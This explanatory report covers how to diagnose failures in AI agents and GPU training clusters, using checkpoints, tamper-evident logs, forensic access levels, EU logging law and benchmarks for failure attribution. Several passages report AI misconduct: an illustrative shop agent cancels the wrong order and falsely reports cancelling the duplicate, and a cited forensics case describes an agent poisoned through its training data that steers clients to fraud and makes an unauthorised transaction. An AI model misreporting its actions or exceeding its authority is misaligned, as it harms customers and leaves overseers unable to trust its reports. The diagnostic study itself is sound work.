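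This applies Wang and colleagues' test for a responsible step, f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. Here σ is the run, f is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and g(σ, i) is the same run with step i corrected. The formula assumes that the corrected run has one definite outcome, but sampling is random, so the engineer has to resume several times and compare how often each version fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer restores the checkpoint before step 9 and resumes it 20 times unchanged, and the agent cancels order A in 19 runs. The engineer then puts Monday's date back into the summary, changes nothing else, and resumes it another 20 times. This time the agent cancels order A in only 4 runs. The missing date evidently made a large difference. A careful engineer would also try adding an irrelevant date instead, because any extra text changes the prompt and could make the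 agent more cautious for reasons unrelated to the record's age.

Checkpoints also help an engineer find when the failure became inevitable, the question Huo and colleagues ask. The engineer resumes the run from several points without changing anything. Let p be the share of resumed runs that fail.

| Resumed from | Runs that cancel order A, out of 20 | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before step 3 (search) | 12 | 0.60 |
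| Before step 6 (compaction) | 12 | 0.60 |
| After step 6 | 19 | 0.95 |
| After step 9 (cancellation) | 20 | 1.00 |

In these invented results, p jumps at step 6. Before compaction, the agent had a fair chance of recovering, because some summaries would keep the date and the agent might check the record again. With 20 runs, a share of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11. A rise from 0.60 to 0.95 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 easily could be.

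The outdated record produces no jump in p. Every run resumed from before step 3 receives the same record, so this fault raises p throughout the table. To expose it, the engineer has to replace the record with a current one and resume. Resuming runs unchanged shows where the agent lost its chances to recover, but to find the causes, the engineer has to change something. Someone who looked only for the jump would fix the compaction code but not the search tool.

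Like any rerun, this depends on restoring the agent's surroundings as well as its text. Here the engineer needs the search tool's copy as it was on Wednesday and a test version of the cancellation tool.

### Snapshots saved on a trigger

Keeping a checkpoint for every decision of every run can be expensive and requires storing a lot of customer data. A common compromise is to record continuously into a short buffer that overwrites its oldest entries, and to save the contents permanently only when something triggers a snapshot. Engineers use these ring buffers in the clusters that train models.

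The trigger has to fire before the recorder overwrites its record of the cause. If the buffer holds the last L minutes, a snapshot triggered at time t includes a cause that occurred at time c only if t − c ≤ L. In the table, the shop's buffer holds ten minutes and the whole printer run takes two, so a trigger at any point in the run captures everything since the run began.

| Trigger | When it fires in the printer case | What the snapshot contains |
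| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool returns an error | Never | There is no snapshot |
| A run takes twice as long as usual | Never | There is no snapshot |
| The harness is about to compact the history | Step 6 | The record with its date, but not the cancellation |
| The agent asks to cancel an order | Step 9 | The record, the summary and the agent's request |
| A customer complains | Two days later | Nothing from the run |

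The obvious triggers, errors and delays, are useless here because the failure was silent. A complaint is a reliable sign that something went wrong, but it arrives long after the buffer has overwritten the relevant records. The best trigger in this table is the request to cancel, which fires because the next action would be hard to undo, whether or not anything looks wrong.

Such a trigger also fires for correct cancellations. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and 500 lead to a cancellation, the shop saves 500 snapshots, nearly all from successful runs. At 400 KB of text each, they take up only 200 MB a day. The larger drawback is that the shop now has detailed records of 500 customers' conversations.

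Busy systems face a similar choice with traces, since many keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the operation, provider, model and server address when a span starts, because software may use them to decide whether to keep it. That decision comes before anyone knows how the run will end. A system that keeps a random 1% of its traces has a 1% chance of having the trace of any particular failure. Deciding after the run ends would require holding every trace until then, and a silent failure would still look like a success. OpenTelemetry makes one useful exception for message text stored outside the trace, advising recording software to run the upload routine whether or not the trace is in the sample.

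An archive of triggered snapshots is also a biased sample. If compaction is the trigger, every saved run contains a compaction, so the operator cannot tell from the archive whether runs with compaction fail more often than runs without it. For comparison, the operator should also save a random sample of runs that did not set off the trigger.

### Protecting the log from later changes

Whoever keeps the log may be the party at fault. If the customer sues over the printer, the shop could edit the record's date at step 3 to make its search tool appear to have been up to date. Hash chaining makes such an edit detectable.

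A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the recorder computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

for each entry, starting from an agreed value h(0). Each fingerprint thus depends on the current entry and, through the previous fingerprint, on every entry before it. If someone alters entry 3, then h(3) changes, which changes h(4), and so on up to h(12). An auditor who has a trustworthy copy of h(12) recomputes the chain from the altered log and gets a different result.

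The protection depends on that copy. Someone who controls both the log and the latest hash can alter entry 3, recompute everything after it and replace h(12), and the forged chain will be consistent. They can also delete the last few entries, since the first nine entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. So the shop has to regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside its control. If it does this every hour, it can still rewrite the entries since the last deposit without anyone noticing.

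Hash chaining proves only that the log has not changed since somebody outside received the hash. It cannot show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The agent's false report at step 12 that it had cancelled the duplicate goes into the chain just as a correct report would. Hash chaining also cannot reveal an event that the recorder never logged.

A chain can also make it harder to delete personal data on request, because removing an entry breaks every later link. One solution is to put only a fingerprint of each entry in the chain and keep the entry itself elsewhere, so the shop can delete the text and leave the chain intact. The shop should add a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a short entry by guessing. For example, a computer can try all million possible six-digit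 order numbers in seconds.

### What disappears first, and who can reach it

After a failure that nobody prepared for, investigators have to decide what to save first. The long-standing advice in digital forensics, the collection of evidence from computers, is to start with whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose such an ordering, called an order of volatility, for AI systems.

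| Order | Evidence | Whether investigators can recover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model, including activations | Rarely, and usually only with instruments installed beforehand |
| 2 | The full prompt as the model received it | Only if someone logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if capture was already running |
| 4 | Working memory of the serving software and the harness | In principle, but the tools for reading it are immature |
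| 5 | Serving logs | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6 | Collections of documents that the agent searches | Yes, but their contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved traces and the agent's long-term memory | Yes, if the harness saved them |
| 8 | Model weights | Easily, for anyone who holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Yes, but usually only the developer has them |

Their practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, no matter how valuable the durable evidence is. This makes sense when investigators have to collect everything eventually, since the durable evidence can wait. But the rule ranks evidence by how fast it disappears, not by how much it explains. Activations come first, although an investigator with the exact prompt and the weights can recompute them almost perfectly. The prompt comes second, although losing it would be much worse. In the printer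 case, the search tool's outdated copy also deserves attention, because the next successful refresh will destroy it.

What investigators can collect also depends on their access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide into three levels. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the developer's records of how it built the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment, with its logs, prompts, searchable documents and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. The levels depend on what someone can obtain, not who they are, so a regulator moves up a level if the developer hands over the weights.

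The paper follows an invented case through all three levels of access. A financial advice firm uses an agent built on another company's model. The agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer, with white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data and reports this with high confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, finds that a suspicious document in the agent's collection does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator with black-box access can show that the agent repeatedly behaved harmfully, but cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in its inputs.

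Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude from this that the party first harmed by an incident often can't get the evidence that best explains it. That is true of poisoned training data, the cause they chose for their case. It fits the printer case less well, because the decisive evidence there is a prompt and a database record that the shop could have saved itself. Even with all the weights, the developer would learn little without the shop's order table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real access is more fragmented than their three levels, and they present the procedure built on those levels as a first framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

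Their most useful proposal is "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, configuration, searchable documents and serving conditions that produced it. This addresses a gap at the black-box level. By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model, and the regulator can't establish which version caused the harm. A trace is a weak substitute because OpenTelemetry's field for the model that replied contains only a name, and the investigator has to trust that the name still refers to the same weights.

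The paper does not design such a mechanism. The developer could, for example, sign each reply together with hashes of the weights and the prompt. A customer could then prove later which weights the developer had claimed to use, but not that it had used them. Like the hash chain, the signature protects a statement from later changes but does not show that the statement is true.

### What the law requires

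The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles deal with logs directly:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use.
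- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They also have to monitor how it works and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents.

None of these duties applies yet. They were to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus. The *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that this amending law took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts.

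The Act is vague about what a log should contain. Article 12 gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. The article gives no such list for systems that rank job applicants. Dehghantanha and Homayoun take Article 12 to require enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned. If they are right, a default trace would probably fall short, because it lacks the text the model received. A company might reply that the trace records events automatically, which is what the article literally demands.

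The phrase "under its control" also limits which logs must be kept. A deployer that rents a model controls its own harness logs but not the developer's serving logs, which may be the only record of the model's exact input. Even if each party keeps everything it holds for six months, the record can still have gaps. The Act does not specifically require anyone to keep the prompt before and after each compaction.

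Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe AI forensics as "becoming a legal necessity", and they expect the Act to raise the minimum evidence available to a grey-box investigator. This seems right for high-risk systems, though it will happen later than the original timetable suggested. But many agents are not in that category. Cancelling printer orders, for example, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop would have no duty under these articles to log anything, even after 2028.

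### Privacy and short retention

Most of the detail that makes a record useful for diagnosis also makes it intrusive. A prompt can contain a customer's address, messages and medical history, and a full recording copies them again with every call. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, and Article 19 of the AI Act allows that law to override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. A company therefore has to justify keeping conversations that it might need to diagnose a failure nobody has noticed yet.

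Short retention periods make silent failures harder to diagnose. The longest of Wu's incidents lasted 60 days. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost the first half of the incident, including its start, by the time anyone noticed. Access rules can also hinder an investigation when the data still exists, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025.

Developers can reduce the conflict in several ways, each of which limits diagnosis. Removing names and numbers from the text protects customers, but if the shop blanks out order numbers, nobody can tell order A from order B. Replacing each number with a consistent code keeps the orders distinct but changes the tokens, so an investigator can no longer replay exactly what the model received. Storing the original text separately, under strict access rules and for a shorter time than the rest of the trace, keeps exact replay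 possible until that text is deleted. A shop could also delete ordinary transcripts quickly and keep only the triggered snapshots, but it would then lose the record of any failure the trigger missed.

The least intrusive option is to log the few facts that would expose a particular fault. In the printer case, these are the record's date and the date of the order's last change, which the shop could keep for years with little risk to anyone's privacy. But the shop would have had no reason to log these dates unless it already suspected that its search tool might return old records.

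## Operating data from training clusters and serving fleets

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, working together for weeks. They exchange results at every step, and none can continue for long until the others finish that step, so one faulty GPU can slow or stop the rest. Several companies have published how often this happens and how their engineers find the fault. They have published much less about serving, the running of finished models to answer users' requests.

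### How often training fails

Meta's 2024 figures for Llama 3 are still the usual reference point. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs. That is about one failure per 2,100 days of GPU time at Meta and one per 1,600 in Lablup's cluster. The rates are close, although the companies may not have counted the same things.

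At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half-hour. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links can expect its first failure after about 26 minutes. Both figures are projections, not counts from a cluster of that size.

Other published rates are harder to compare. *Mycroft* (2025) lists a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance, but these rates mean little without the size of each cluster. A company with an unusually bad record also has good reason not to publish it.

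The recorded causes of failures depend partly on the monitoring tools. Lablup relied mainly on error codes from the GPUs' driver software, and its largest named category, with 5 of the 17 failures, was faults in the connections between GPUs in the same machine. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that these made up only 1.7% of faults at ByteDance, while memory errors made up 38.9%. A network card that drops out produces no GPU driver error code, so Lablup's method would miss it.

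Operators often get a job running again without a diagnosis. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from training. They sometimes did so because of a confirmed fault and sometimes because the machine seemed slow. When software restarted failed jobs automatically, 4 of 12 series of attempts (33%) succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. But failures were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so the automatic restarts may have involved easier cases.

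### A hung job

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 55,365 incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. Of these incidents, 9.9% were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without crashing.

Most hangs involve a collective operation, in which a group of workers (processes that usually control one GPU each) combine their results. In an "all-reduce", for example, every worker contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum. If one worker never joins, the others wait indefinitely. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, therefore has a watchdog that stops the job when an operation runs longer than a time limit, ten minutes by default.

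The watchdog's error message is of little use for diagnosis. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* explains that the worker that reports the timeout rarely caused it, and usually arrived on time and waited. Flight Recorder, the tool the article describes, has each worker keep a record of its most recent collective operations in a ring buffer. Each entry contains the operation's sequence number, type, data size, state (scheduled, started or completed) and the chain of function calls that led to it. When one watchdog detects a timeout, it signals all the workers over a separate channel to write their buffers to disk, because a hung worker might not do so by itself.

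Suppose a job with eight workers, numbered 0 to 7, stops. The error message comes from worker 2 and names operation 1,042. The eight buffers show the following.

| Worker | Operation 1,041 | Operation 1,042 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | Completed | Started |
| 5 | Completed | No entry |

Seven workers are waiting for worker 5, which never got past 1,041. An engineer who had only the error message would have started with worker 2, or with the network. The buffers also narrow down the cause. Worker 5 completed its last operation and never scheduled the next, so either its ordinary program code got stuck or took a different path, or its GPU hung in between. Other patterns would suggest other causes:

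- If worker 5 had started 1,041 but not completed it, while the others had, the engineer would suspect the network or a faulty GPU.
- If worker 5 had an entry for 1,042 with a different type of operation, the program had probably taken a different path on that worker.
- If the type matched but the size of the data did not, someone had probably set up the operation wrongly.

Flight Recorder cannot show what worker 5 did after 1,041, because it records only collective operations. PyTorch recommends combining it with stack traces, which list the functions each worker's main program was executing at the timeout. If the trace showed worker 5 waiting for a file, the engineer would check the storage system next. *Distributed Debug Server*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a tool under development that shows both kinds of evidence for all workers in one place.

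A ring buffer suits this kind of failure well because a stuck job soon stops adding entries. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs* gives the default size as 2,000 entries. If each training step used 100 operations, the buffer would cover only the last 20 steps, perhaps a minute or two, but the evidence would still survive the ten-minute wait. The printer shop kept serving other customers after its failure, so new entries could overwrite the evidence in its buffer. Flight Recorder's setting for writing the buffers to disk on a timeout is off by default, so an engineer has to turn it on before the job hangs.

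Meta turns it on for all jobs in most of its training systems and obtains a complete set of buffers nearly every time. More than 60% of its timeouts began in ordinary program code on the CPU, and 20–30% came from the network or hardware. Almost all the timeouts involved workers that had got out of sync, so a longer time limit would not have helped. Only one of the four training systems in this breakdown trains language models, and the other three train recommendation models, so the shares may not hold for language models generally.

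Meta's engineers also built a display for the buffers, with a row for each worker in each group, a column for each operation, and colours showing the type of operation and the code that called it. In one case, every worker appeared to be in the same type of operation, but the call chains showed that some had already moved on to a second operation of that type because the previous one had the wrong input sizes. PyTorch says that diagnosis without Flight Recorder can take hours or longer, but does not give a measurement of how much time the tool saves.

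### Comparing machines that should behave alike

It is hard to set fixed alarm thresholds for a training cluster because normal readings vary from job to job. Minder, ByteDance's tool for detecting faulty machines, instead compares the machines within a job. They do nearly identical work, so one that behaves differently from the rest may be faulty.

For each signal, such as processor use or network traffic, Minder passes the readings through a small neural network that removes noise. It then adds up the distances from each machine's readings to those of every other machine. Suppose seven machines each send 100 pause requests (signals for the network to hold back data) a second, and an eighth sends 900. The eighth differs by 800 from each of the other seven, so its total is 5,600, while each of the others has a total of 800. If a heavier job made all eight send 900, every total would be zero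 and Minder would not raise an alarm.

Minder raises an alert only if the same machine stands out for about four minutes, which filters out brief fluctuations. It checks the signals one at a time, starting with those that were most informative in past faults, and stops at the first one on which a machine stands out. The comparison itself identifies the machine and the signal, so no separate program has to explain the alert.

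Such an explanation is a clue to the fault but not a full diagnosis. In one ByteDance job, a link inside one of 128 machines slowed down, filling the buffer of the machine's network card and slowing the entire job for 40 minutes while several teams searched for the cause. Pause requests were abnormal in every case of a slow link that Deng and colleagues examined, but also in 8.6% of memory errors and 19.0% of errors in GPU programs. Allowing for how common each fault is, slow links make up a little under half of the faults with abnormal pause requests, compared with about 7% of all classified faults. Abnormal processor use is a weaker clue, since memory errors make up 53% of the faults that involve it, compared with 43% of all classified faults.

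Deng and colleagues tested Minder on real faults from jobs with between 4 and more than 1,500 machines. They collected 150 faults over nine months and used the first three months of data to train the neural networks. Minder's precision was 0.904 and its recall, the share of faults for which it found the right machine, was 0.883. A standard statistical method scored 0.788 and 0.767. In this test, an alert that names the wrong machine during a real fault lowers recall, not precision as it usually would, so the share of alerts that name the right machine may be below 90%.

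Minder's reported reaction time of 3.6 seconds covers only fetching and processing the data once a check begins. Minder runs checks at intervals of, for example, eight minutes, and a machine has to stand out for four minutes before Minder raises an alert. With these settings, an alert would arrive roughly 4 to 12 minutes after the readings diverge. This is still much faster than manual diagnosis, which took over half an hour on average and sometimes days.

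The test included only faults where engineers could confirm which machine was responsible. Hardware faults are easier to confirm than errors of judgement, because an engineer can remove a machine and test it until it fails again. Engineers can't settle whether the printer agent should have checked the record's date with a comparable test, so high scores on clusters are weak evidence of skill at diagnosing errors of judgement.

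Peer comparison also fails when every machine has the same problem. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that slowed training on about 60 machines but had not appeared in tests on two to four. Five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to find it. In the printer case, every copy of the shop's agent reads from the same outdated database, so none would stand out. A machine can also stand out because it has more work. Lablup cites research by Lin and colleagues in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs. The delays came mostly from unevenly divided work and pauses in the software rather than faulty hardware.

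ByteRobust, the system Wan and colleagues describe, applies peer comparison to hung jobs. It collects stack traces from all the machines and groups identical ones, assuming that most machines are healthy. In their example, machines 0 to 11 have matching traces and machines 12 to 15 do not. Those four belong to one pipeline, in which each machine computes some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. ByteRobust removes all four and restarts the job on spares, without working out which one is at fault.

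ByteDance designed ByteRobust to favor speed over precision. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, the system removes all eight machines in a pipeline, although usually only one or two are faulty, and the full diagnosis can follow later. In one hang, it replaced six machines at once, and engineers needed several days of testing to find that two had defective GPU cores.

ByteRobust also checks the hardware directly. It detects a crashed network card in 30 seconds, a hung GPU driver in 10 seconds and an operating system fault in 2 seconds. Without these checks, engineers would wait about ten minutes for a timeout. With all these methods, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Wan and colleagues had no matching job without ByteRobust, so the figure doesn't show how much ByteRobust contributed.

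### A sudden jump in training loss

The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and it normally falls slowly during training. ByteRobust raises an alarm if the loss rises fivefold or becomes NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 would not trigger this alarm, though it might well worry an engineer watching the curve.

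The symptom doesn't identify the cause, which could be bad data, a bug in the code or faulty hardware. ByteRobust responds with a series of tests and repairs:

1. It runs standard tests on the GPUs and the network.
2. Every machine then computes one training step of a small reference model from the same input. Their outputs should match to the last bit, so any machine that differs is faulty.
3. If all the machines pass, the system restarts the job in case the problem was temporary.
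4. If the problem returns, the system goes back to an earlier version of the training code.
5. If training still fails, the system replays the job on separate groups of machines.

ByteRobust diagnoses a failure by the repair that fixes it. For example, if training succeeds with the older code, ByteRobust attributes the failure to the newer version. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since an intermittent hardware fault might not have recurred. In 19 large jobs, plain restarts resolved 22.70% of all failures. ByteRobust classifies these as temporary faults without identifying their cause.

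NaN values made up only 0.3% of ByteDance's incidents but took an average of 4,289 seconds (about 71 minutes) to resolve, compared with 93 seconds for errors in GPU programs.

### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In training, an all-reduce then adds the wrong number to those from the other workers, so the corruption reaches every worker. Flight Recorder would not reveal the error because it records the type and size of each operation but not the numbers. Minder might not detect it either, since the faulty machine can run at normal speed.

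*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta as attributing six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google as estimating one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures are probably too low, because they include only corruption that somebody noticed. Direct tests also miss some corruption. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of cases at ByteDance.

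As a last resort, ByteRobust replays the job on groups of machines, and it needs only two rounds to find one faulty machine. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 computes wrongly. In the first round, the system divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines and runs a smaller version of the job on each group. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second round, the system regroups all 24 by the remainder when the machine's number is divided by 6, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups, so it must be the faulty one.

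This works if the fault shows up in both rounds. A fault that appeared in half of all replays would show up in both rounds only a quarter of the time. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find machines with an intermittent fault of this kind.

Experiments help explain why the damage is hard to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on faulty machines, which a cloud provider had withdrawn from service, with models trained on healthy ones. Most errors were small, but they could still change the final weights and sometimes make the loss jump. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest immediate error isn't always the most harmful, since some errors fade while others bias later training. An alarm for large jumps can therefore miss lasting damage.

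*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that recomputing the latest training step when a detector raised an alarm effectively limited the damage from corruption. The largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a cluster with thousands of GPUs.

### An agent that investigates alarms at Amazon

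The most detailed recent account for serving is Amazon's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). It describes how the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, uses a Kiro agent to investigate alarms from the service. The agent works out whether an alarm is real, what broke and which customers it affects. Amazon sells the software that runs this agent, so the account is also advertising.

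When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a new agent session for it. The agent searches logs and other records, and can consult 107 playbooks for particular kinds of incident. It has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. When a decision is ambiguous, it asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. It links each claim on the ticket to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check the evidence.

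In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stopping midway. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had ruled out several explanations but left two open, a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity. These need different repairs, and an engineer then had to decide what to do.

An earlier case is more convincing. Errors on a new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the part of the service that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two parts, while the rest had none. This is the same peer comparison, applied to servers instead of training machines. The uneven split suggested that the parts had unequal quotas, and a check of the settings then revealed a bug in another system.

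Amazon says the agent runs about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu also admits that the system stored some wrong text as lessons for future sessions, and that the agent copied information from an outdated document into tickets. As in the printer case, where the source was an old record, the agent passed on outdated information as fact.

Somarouthu doesn't report how often the agent's diagnoses were correct, or how engineers without it performed on similar alarms. An investigation that ends quickly with the wrong cause still counts towards the median time. The alarms also limit the evidence, because they mostly measure things like availability and speed. A service can pass such checks while its answers get worse, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

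*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) doesn't test these claims, but it found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents with language models in Microsoft's services. The time needed to limit the damage also differed considerably from that for other cloud services. The first finding makes it plausible that an agent with access to infrastructure logs would have useful evidence for many incidents, but it doesn't show that the agent interprets the evidence correctly. To test that, Amazon could randomly assign alarms to engineers with and without the agent. Once the cause of each alarm is clear, someone who doesn't know which group handled it could check the diagnosis.

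## Benchmarks for locating the fault in an agent's transcript

A benchmark can measure the share of diagnoses that are correct, a figure missing from Amazon's account. Researchers collect transcripts of failed runs, people mark the fault in each one, and a program tries to identify the same fault. The program is usually a judge, a language model that receives the transcript and answers a question about it. The judge's score depends both on how well it interprets the transcript and on which fault people marked, and people often find the fault hard to mark.

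### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automatic failure attribution as a research problem and built a benchmark for it, Who&When. They apply the counterfactual test described earlier, whether correcting a step would have turned failure into success, and call the earliest step that passes it the decisive error. In the notation used above for checkpoints, the decisive step of a failed run σ is

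i* = min { i : f(g(σ, i)) = 1 }

where g(σ, i) is the run with step i corrected, and f is 1 for a run that succeeds.

In the printer case, correcting any one of steps 3, 6 and 9 might have been enough, and the definition selects step 3 because it came first. Annotators could still disagree, because the definition concerns mistakes by an agent, and the agent's search at step 3 was sensible; the fault was in the tool. An annotator who doesn't count that search as a mistake would probably choose step 9, since the harness carried out step 6 and Who&When assigns every step to an agent.

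Another weakness of the definition is that, taken literally, it makes the first mistake in a run decisive almost automatically. When Zhang and colleagues imagine a step corrected, they also correct the later actions, which repairs any unrelated mistakes that follow. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run where this may have happened. The agent in charge recovered from the step marked in Who&When by handing the job from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run failed only later, after an agent invented a file path.

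Barke and colleagues therefore look for the first "unrecoverable" failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. The table applies all three definitions to the printer case.

| Definition | Decisive step in the printer case |
| --- | --- |
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success (Zhang and colleagues) | 3, or 9 if the search was not a mistake |
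| First unrecoverable failure (Barke and colleagues) | 3 if this means that the agent did not recover, 9 if it means that the agent no longer could |
| Failure with the greatest effect on the outcome (Bi and colleagues) | Open to judgement; 6 is a candidate because the invented replays failed much more often after it |

A benchmark score therefore measures agreement with one definition of the fault. A judge that answered "step 6" could lead the shop to a real defect in its harness and still get no credit.

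### Who marked the faults

In Who&When (2025), the task is to identify one decisive step in each failed run. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark every error they could find, with its type and location, in traces recorded in OpenTelemetry's format. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in a run and then picked out the critical one. Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata by planting faults that made successful runs fail.

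| Benchmark | Contents | Evidence that the labels are reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Three experts, each unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, settled doubtful cases by discussion |
| TRAIL | 148 runs, some successful, with 841 errors | Four annotators; the team reports high agreement, measured on 63 separate traces |
| AgentRx | 170 failed runs | Three annotators; κ = 0.89 on 30 runs |
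| AgentErrata | Successful runs with planted faults | The team knows where it planted each fault |

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and c is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and chance would give 20%, κ is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Barke and colleagues discuss AgentRx's high κ of 0.89 as evidence that annotators used the nine failure categories consistently. Annotators could still agree that an agent misread a tool's output but disagree about which step was critical.

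The experts spent 84 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, about 27 minutes each, so their uncertainty wasn't due to haste. They sometimes had to revisit websites to find out whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Planting a fault in a successful run avoids most of these arguments. The original run shows that the agent can succeed without the fault, so the label comes close to meeting the counterfactual test. But planted faults, such as making an agent stop too early, may be easier to spot than natural ones.

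### How a judge searches a transcript

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole transcript and names the responsible agent and the step in one answer.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads the run from the beginning, one step at a time, and says after each step whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first step it objects to.
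- **Binary search.** The judge says whether the mistake is in the first or the second half of the run. It then receives only that half and answers the same question, until one step is left.

Long runs are hard for binary search and step-by-step judging. A binary search through 128 steps takes seven answers, and if each is right 80% of the time, all seven will be right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). A judge that reads step by step and wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will reach step 30 without a false alarm only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). A judge that reads the whole transcript at once gives only one answer, but it has to pick out the one line that reveals the fault from the entire text.

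All three could fail on the printer run for a different reason. The transcript doesn't show that the customer changed the order on Tuesday, so a judge would have no reason to flag Monday's date at step 3. A judge given the correct answer, that B was the order to cancel, could at least work backwards from it. Zhang and colleagues tested their judges both with and without the correct answer.

AgentRx, the method of Barke and colleagues, first checks each step against constraints, which are conditions that a sound run should meet:

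1. A model writes general constraints from the descriptions of the agent's tools and, where there is one, the company's policy.
2. For each step, the model adds constraints based on the task and on what has happened so far.
3. Every constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which then has to hold. Ordinary code checks assertions about structured data, and a language model checks the rest.
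4. The software logs each violation together with the evidence for it.
5. A judge reads the transcript and the log and chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It can overrule the log.

In one example, an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, and a constraint checks that number by counting the options in the tool's response. For the printer run, the guard could be "this step calls `cancel_order`" and the assertion "the agent has read a record of this order dated today". Step 9 violates this constraint, and Monday's date is the evidence, which an operator could check in seconds. However, the software would find the violation only if the shop's policy contained such a rule or the model happened to generate one. It would also point to step 9, so someone would still have to find the search tool's outdated copy.

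### How often the judges are right

A judge that picks a step at random from a 30-step run is right 3.3% of the time. Coding agents often take more than 40 steps to fix a reported bug, according to Huo and colleagues, and a random guess in those runs is right less than 2.5% of the time. Random guesses are right much more often in very short runs.

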